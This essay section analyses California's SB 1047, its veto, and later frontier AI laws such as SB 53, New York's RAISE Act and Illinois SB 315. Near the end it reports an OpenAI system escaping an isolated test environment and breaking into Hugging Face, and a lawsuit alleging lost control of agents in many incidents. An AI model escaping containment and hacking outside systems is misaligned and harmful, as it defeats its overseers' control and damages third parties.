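The bill required the Government Operations Agency to issue safety guidance by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, including "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. But developers only had to consider this guidance, along with industry best practices and the advice of NIST, the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute and other reputable bodies. Mowshowitz called "shall consider" a weak standard and took it to mean that the guidance would help determine what was reasonable.

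Guidance could have filled gaps in the bill. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) observes that SB 1047 did not explicitly require developers to test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Without both results, an outsider cannot tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely refuses to share it. The paper suggests that later guidance might have required both tests, but under the final text, a developer with a good reason could have declined to follow that guidance.

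The agency's audit regulations, by contrast, would have been binding. They would have covered the independence and quality of audits, but not which safeguards developers should use. The agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue the first set, a year after audits were due to begin. Until then, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to guide them, and the field had very little experience to draw on. An audit would have had to cover both whether Larkspur ran the tests in its protocol, which would have been easy to check, and whether those tests amounted to reasonable care, which would have been much harder to judge.

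Audits were also the requirement most likely to add costs for a company that was already careful. Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave an 81% chance that an audit would be available for less than $500,000, or 0.5% of a $100 million training bill. It was his own market and few people had traded on it, so the figure is little more than an informed guess.

The bill required the nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's guidance and regulations before they took effect. The board would have had the industry and open-source seats from the June draft, plus experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. The bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone or having a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could dismiss that member without cause. A governor who disliked the board's direction could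 therefore have dismissed five of the nine, although the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements.

### Whether "reasonable" was too uncertain

Rinehart (2024), in *California's SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (American Enterprise Institute), objected that the bill relied on reasonableness, which is "notoriously tricky to define in the law". He quoted an online commenter who had applied the Hand formula to the end of the world. If the possible loss is infinite, a developer must take every precaution it can. Even if the loss is only $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, a 10% chance of it would justify spending up to $10 trillion on a precaution. The commenter admitted that no court would hear such a case, because nobody would be left to sue.

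The formula compares the cost of a precaution with the risk that precaution removes, so it does not require unlimited spending to prevent a finite loss. Spending $10 trillion would make sense only if it eliminated the whole danger. Lowering the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a million would justify spending $100 million. Rinehart still had a point, because that is a lot of money for a change nobody can measure. When the possible loss is enormous, tiny differences between guessed probabilities change how much spending the formula requires.

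*AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a post in the newsletter *Accountable AI* about an earlier draft of the bill, defends the same flexibility. It says that AI safety has no bright lines, even for developers doing their best, and that reasonable care does not require them to guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* adds that developers already owe reasonable care under tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and that the bill made this duty clearer.

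The four factors made a familiar legal standard somewhat clearer, but van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose frontier models. They said it was unclear how courts would define these companies' duty or decide which injuries were foreseeable. Developers would also have faced the standard sooner under the bill, because negligence cases usually begin after an injury, whereas an auditor would have had to form a view every year.

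A more precise law would also have had problems. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis of liability because AI models are too varied and change too quickly for more specialised doctrines to fit them well. He also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that government or neutral experts must check their work in advance. SB 1047 partly met this need by requiring tests, records and audits, and a developer that avoided looking for dangers would have done badly on the fourth factor. The bill's legal uncertainty would have been a real burden, but it would have fallen on a few rich companies, and removing it would have required the Legislature to know which tests and safeguards worked.

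### The steamboat precedent

Another criticism is that SB 1047 repeated a mistake Congress made with steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress responded with an Act requiring owners to have their boats inspected. Boilers had to be safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the Act did not define either word. Local judges appointed the inspectors, who each decided what was safe enough. In 1852 the *Henry Clay*, carrying about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, was wrecked on the Hudson River, and at least 70 people died.

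Congress passed a stricter Act 33 days later. It specified boiler materials, pressure tests and the number of lifeboats, and required pilots and engineers to be licensed. But enforcement remained local. In 1865 the *Sultana*, carrying more than 2,400 people and with a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 or more. An Act of 1871 created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, which could set safety rules, inspect vessels, license officers and investigate accidents.

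The comparison fits the release ban and the general duty of care, where "unreasonable" and "appropriate" are as open to interpretation as "suitable" was in 1838. It fits the protocol less well, because the 1838 Act did not make shipowners write down how many lifeboats they considered suitable, publish the number and then carry that many. SB 1047 required something very similar of AI developers. Congress had also seen enough steamboat accidents by 1852 to know which rules to write, whereas California had no such experience with frontier AI in 2024.

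The *Sultana* is more troubling for the bill's defenders. Its owners were already subject to detailed rules, but officials failed to enforce them, and Congress responded by letting one national body of qualified inspectors make and apply the rules. The August amendments removed SB 1047's nearest equivalent to that body, the Frontier Model Division. The remaining agency could have made binding rules for auditors but not for developers' safeguards, and each developer would have hired its own auditors.

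## The veto of September 2024 and the laws that followed

In his veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with a good deal of Wiener's case. He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with people who thought a state had no role in regulating risks to national security. He objected mainly to how the bill selected the models it covered and to the evidence behind it:

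- Cost and computing power are poor guides to a system's actual risks.
- Smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".
- The bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.
- Regulation of a young technology has to adapt, and it should rest on evidence about where AI systems are heading. Newsom pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing and to risk analyses by his own agencies.

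Newsom's main complaint concerned coverage, the most rule-like part of the bill. A model was covered if it exceeded two numerical thresholds, whatever it could do. Newsom never used the words "prescriptive" or "goal-based", but the two terms help to show what he was criticising. He did not discuss the audits, the penalties or the wording of the duty of care.

Earlier drafts made exceptions to the computing threshold in both directions. The limited duty exemption excluded large models that were plainly harmless, and another clause covered models that performed about as well as those above the threshold. The Legislature removed both provisions, which left the bill that reached Newsom more open to his objection than the one Wiener had introduced.

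### Strict duties for harmless uses

Newsom wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. This is a poor description of the duty of reasonable care, because the care that the law expects grows and shrinks with the risk. Suppose Larkspur offers its model only as a spelling checker, through a website that returns nothing but corrected text. The website would be almost no use to anyone building a weapon, so Larkspur would need few safeguards on it. (It would still need to stop thieves from copying the model, since a thief would not be limited to spelling.)

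The description fits the fixed duties better. Larkspur's model would have needed a full protocol, a shutdown capability and a yearly audit even if it had been used only to check spelling.

Regulating by deployment makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring decisions, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. It works less well for a general-purpose model that anyone can ask about anything, and it can miss dangers that arise before release. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applied only to high-risk deployments would probably not have covered that test.

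### Computing power and cost as thresholds

The Government Operations Agency's power to revise the computing threshold partly addresses the complaint about adaptability. But a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency could not change that figure. Lowering the computing threshold would therefore not have brought in any model that cost less.

As prices fell, the cost floor would soon have determined which models the law covered, and larger and larger models would have been exempt. In one projection, the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations falls from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029, or roughly 28% a year. At a steady rate, it would drop below $100 million by 2026. By 2029, a developer could perform about 3.2 × 10^26 operations for $100 million.

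The cost of using AI has fallen much faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. This estimate covers running models rather than training them, so it cannot be compared directly with the bill's floor. It does support Newsom's broader point that an ability found only in expensive systems one year may be cheap the next. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The model reportedly cost only $6 million, although the full cost of the work behind it seems to have been much higher.

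The case for thresholds is that a developer can estimate its computing and costs before training starts, whereas nobody can measure the danger of a model that does not exist yet. A start-up with $5 million to spend knows immediately that the law does not apply to it. Newsom's alternative was to evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors", which would have required someone to assess small models too, at least enough to find out which ones were safe to ignore.

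Size is also a reasonable guide to where new dangers will appear first. Anthropic, one of the richest developers, gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April 2026. CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models after Mythos was said to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities. A threshold will probably catch an ability like that when it is new but miss it a few years later, when cheaper models have it too. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by also letting its AI Office designate individual models below its computing threshold, though this means smaller developers lose some certainty.

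### The California Report and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom commissioned the study that became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025. According to CSIS, it treated transparency as central and recommended outside testing of models and protection for whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, traces California's later approach to this report. Under that approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. Nine days after the veto, *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) had already used the phrase "trust but verify" for SB 1047 itself and urged lawmakers to keep that approach.

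Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept more of SB 1047's reliance on developers' own judgment than of its checks on them. Newsom signed it in September 2025 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act does not set the standard of safety that the framework has to meet. It has no general duty of reasonable care, no compulsory audit and no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

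CSIS found that in July 2025 lawmakers added a requirement for developers to hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, publication and honesty, but leaves out the special liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had suggested. It allows 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested in 2024, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

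SB 53 dropped both SB 1047's clearest goals and its prescriptive rules on audits and shutdowns. Those goals were in the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 is mostly management-based regulation, with some fixed rules on reporting, so it is not a goal-based replacement for a prescriptive bill. Developers still owe reasonable care under ordinary tort law.

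SB 53 did little about the thresholds that Newsom had criticised. It keeps the figure of 10^26 operations and replaces the training-cost test with a test of whether the developer's revenue was at least $500 million in the previous year. Revenue is an even weaker sign of danger than training cost. A developer with revenue of $400 million last year does not need to publish a framework, but if its revenue reaches $600 million this year, it will have to, even if its model is the same.

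An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the Attorney General to report to the Legislature if smaller or less advanced developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk. Lawmakers would then have had to pass another law to cover those developers. CSIS thinks this clause could have eased Newsom's concern about small models, but the final law omits it too.

Newsom signed SB 53, which has much the same kind of threshold as the bill he had vetoed. A likely reason is that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light. SB 53 also partly met his demand for evidence. Ziosi and colleagues describe its purpose as generating information about AI risks, so that lawmakers neither lock in bad policies too early nor wait too long.

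### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. An earlier version had the same thresholds as SB 1047 and required outside evaluation, but the final version dropped the evaluation requirement and adopted SB 53's revenue test. Illinois lawmakers approved SB 315 in 2026. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted their laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026).

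CSIS's comparison shows how these laws differ from the bill that Newsom vetoed:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit or evaluation | Required | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
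| Main measure of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The newer laws replace "mass casualties" with a numerical threshold, which makes them more precise than SB 1047 on that point. They are also narrower, because they lack SB 1047's catch-all category for other grave harms.

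Illinois is the most interesting of the three for the argument about prescription. Kohler and Klaus report that critics of SB 1047's audits feared auditors would lock in the practices of an immature field and make liability depend on best practices that did not exist. Kohler and Klaus thought outside checks could help better standards develop. Illinois will provide the first real evidence from an American state, but its law is too new to show who was right.

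California took a step in the same direction on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

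### How good the companies' own frameworks are

SB 53 relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so its effect depends heavily on what those frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve that developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might be, for example, whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

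Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also combined the best score that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%, so a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors had already promised.

The low scores should be interpreted cautiously. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious, and industries like aviation took decades to develop their practices. The scores measure written commitments, so a careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one that publishes little. A company also gets credit for having a threshold, even if the threshold is far too high. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The documents were voluntary and mostly written before SB 53 took effect, so the scores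 are a baseline for the law rather than a measure of its effects.

Stelling and colleagues' more serious finding for SB 53 is that the documents are vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. A company that says it may consider a pause has not broken its word if it carries on. The Act allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, but the researchers think it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

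Companies can also remove promises that become inconvenient. A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded them in tests of hacking ability. xAI left them out of the final framework, published in August 2025. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's reasonable-care test for protocols, so a developer that fears fines has a reason to promise less.

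The Midas Project, a watchdog group, could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework only because the framework made a specific commitment. OpenAI published the framework under SB 53 in May 2026 and committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had since released three models without assigning the tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI is "confident" it complies and that it assessed the models under a different internal framework. The Midas Project says that other framework has no category for loss of control.

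### The Hugging Face attack and California's suit

By early December 2026, the state had taken no publicly known enforcement action under SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face, which looked like an obvious occasion for enforcement, did not meet the Act's reporting threshold. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

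SB 1047 might not have prevented the attack. Its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk exempted evaluation, which is what OpenAI was doing. Its 72-hour reporting rule would have applied only if the incident had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that. But its duty of reasonable care would also have applied before release, so the Attorney General could have asked a court whether OpenAI had taken enough care to contain its models.

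Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a breach of another statute, possibly including SB 53, can support a claim under it. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

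Bonta alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored signs that the models had escaped, broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

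The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000, although it could count them differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he wants the court to order changes to its practices. To write those orders, a judge would have to decide how a company should contain and monitor AI agents during testing, under laws even more general than the "reasonable care" standard that critics of SB 1047 had found too vague.
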